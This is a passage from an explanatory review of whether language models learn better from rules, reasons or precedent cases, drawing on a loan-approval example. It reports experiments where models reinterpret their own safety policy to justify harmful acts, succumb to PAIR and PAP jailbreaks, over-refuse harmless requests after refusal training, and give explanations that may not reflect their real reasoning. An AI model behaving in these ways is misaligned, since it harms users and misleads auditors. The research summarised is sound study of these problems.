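In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should behave in certain ways, though it kept some firm rules for high-stakes matters. Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence that training on the content of a constitution can improve behaviour. They don't compare the new document with the old list, so we can't tell from their results whether replacing principles with explanations helped.

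Li and colleagues come closer with a smaller experiment. They wrote three documents around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The models received equal amounts of training on each. Both longer documents led to less misaligned behaviour than the bare rules.

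The reasons reduced one kind of failure more than the subrules did, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. With Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The experiment tested only five rules and two fairly small models, so it is limited evidence about a long constitution, but it does suggest that a developer with room for another page should consider using it for reasons.

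### When cases do better than guidelines

Even a good set of principles needs interpretation. The American Constitution is only four pages long, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, and its readers have argued about its meaning since it was written. Past decisions can show what a vague rule means in practice.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this on two tasks, deciding whether to remove comments from online communities and rating how toxic posts were. Their system retrieved the 15 most similar past cases, a person or a language model marked which were real precedents, and the verdicts on those precedents determined the decision. For comparison, people or the same language models decided using the written guidelines instead. Chen and Zhang measured how often each method matched the community's or group's actual judgments.

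With precedents, language models were 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate in four of the five groups, and people were 16.0 to 23.3 points more accurate in the same four. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, neither difference was statistically significant.

These gains are large, but the design favours precedents. The past cases and the test cases were random samples from the same data, so the precedents contained direct evidence of the habits that the test measured. The gains also depended on the precedents being binding. When people read the same cases but could decide as they liked, they did not do significantly better in the four groups than with guidelines. Much of the benefit therefore came from copying the verdicts of well-chosen neighbours. The bank's original model also copies its neighbours' verdicts, but it chooses those neighbours badly.

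Communities without a suitable record could build one. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a method in *Case Repositories*: start with real questions to an AI, ask experts which facts matter, use a language model to vary those facts, and have members of the public judge the possible responses. They tried the early steps on legal advice, with 33 questions and 20 legal experts. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data, and the experts wanted to know whether any of the users were children. This process could have found the guarantor, because people say what is missing from a case before anyone fixes the list of features.

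*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu et al., 2026) compared rules and cases as training material by fine-tuning two small language models on the same 500 requests. In one condition, the training answers reasoned from detailed safety rules. In another, they reasoned from example cases and a very short rule about respecting social norms and the law. In a third, every answer was a refusal without any reasoning. The tests used harmful requests from a different collection, disguised by two methods called PAIR and PAP. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

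| Training | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Refusals without reasons | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Detailed rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Cases and a short rule | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Training with cases beat training with detailed rules in all four columns and left the models more willing to answer harmless questions. Plain refusals were the best defence in three columns, but they made the models refuse many harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think that long lists of rules make a model look for matches and overlook dangers that aren't listed.

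The winning condition combined cases with a short rule, so the experiment compares that combination with a long list of rules and doesn't test cases alone. Jin and colleagues also developed a stronger method that uses reinforcement learning with cases, and it lowered PAIR's success rate against Llama-3-8B to about 20%. They didn't train a version with detailed rules in the same way, so that improvement may come from the learning method.

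### Precedents next to a written policy

Instead of retraining a model, a bank might show it the lending policy and a few past cases. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this approach on seven current models. They wrote 65 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits under nine policies. Each was a close call that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The researchers showed each request with three nearly identical past cases and changed either the facts of those cases or their recorded verdicts.

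Changing the three recorded verdicts from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points, although the policy and the facts stayed the same. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the increase to 22 points. Three of the other models also followed the recorded verdicts. The largest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. For some models, then, stating a rule doesn't stop a case like G from influencing the decision on the next applicant.

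The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. One guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts. It approved all six when the past cases were weak complaints without verdicts, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. It approved none when they were strong complaints, such as a flat with no running water. All six Claude and GPT models shifted in the same direction, by 13 to 41 points. An earlier section suggested showing loan officers the nearest approvals beside the nearest refusals. A language model shown B and C might judge P less favorably as a result.

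Three people also judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone and agreed on a verdict for 39. DeepSeek matched their verdicts about 20 points more often when the recorded verdicts in all three precedents pointed to the right answer, and 19 points less often when they pointed to the wrong one. The strongest models did better without any precedents. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the people in 94.9% of decisions when it had only the policy. When a search program added similar cases with correct verdicts, its agreement fell by 15 points and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 20.

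This seems to conflict with Chen and Zhang's results because the human verdicts came from different sources. Yao's panel applied a written policy, so a capable model with the same policy already had what it needed. Chen and Zhang's communities had habits that their guidelines didn't fully describe and that a model could learn only from past decisions.

### Principles drawn from cases

Some designs use cases to produce or interpret a principle. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson gave a program medical cases in which a patient had refused treatment, along with verdicts that ethicists agreed on. Each case recorded how far each option respected the patient's autonomy, avoided harm and did good. From these cases, the program induced the principle that a health worker should try again to change the patient's mind when the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either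 do some harm or mean losing a great benefit.

A panel can look for counterexamples, as with any stated standard. But people had to choose the three considerations first, so the program could not have discovered a missing one. The cases may also fit several principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes this point about the examples used to train language models, since a person might choose one answer over another for several unrelated or conflicting reasons.

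Delphi was first trained on people's moral judgments of individual cases. Its developers found that it had absorbed pervasive biases and had learned little about other cultures. They then demonstrated a hybrid version that combines its learned judgments with stated moral rules.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes the reverse order, in which a constitution comes first and a growing body of "AI case law" settles what its principles mean. New cases that expose gaps would join this case law and help train later models. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes a similar working system, which checks images against a written policy using past cases and the reasons for their verdicts.

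### A rule as a standard for auditors

The experiments above mostly test whether a rule makes a model behave better in new situations. A stated rule is also useful to an auditor, who can compare the model's verdicts with it. Anthropic describes its constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude and promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers who publish such documents should also explain how they make models follow them and report how closely the models do so.

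Something can help the auditor check a model without helping to correct it, or the reverse. The auditor has already tested the nearest-neighbour model against the rule "less debt never hurts an applicant", even though nobody can teach that model a rule. Stories about admirable AIs may improve a language model's behaviour without giving the auditor a standard for checking its verdicts.

Training that helps a model generalise may make the model harder to audit. Any clerk can check whether it obeys "refuse anyone whose debt score is 6 or more", but checking whether it has weighed a guarantor's promise sensibly means asking the panel again. Even if reasons work better than bare rules in training, a developer might want to keep some bare rules for testing.

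The auditor also needs a standard that can reveal faults in the document itself. In deliberative alignment, the same policies shape the training answers and guide the model that scores them. If a lending policy overlooked guarantors, a model trained on it could refuse M, cite the policy correctly and receive a high score. Only someone who judged M's case independently of the policy would notice the mistake.

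Citing a rule also doesn't prove that the model followed it, as the models that twisted their own safety policies show. Hu and colleagues could check every step of their models' arithmetic. They found that the models always picked the right line of the program but sometimes miscopied a list of digits, for example by deleting two digits instead of one. A model's explanation of a loan decision has no such steps to check, so the auditor can instead remove the guarantor from M's file and see whether the verdict changes along with the explanation.
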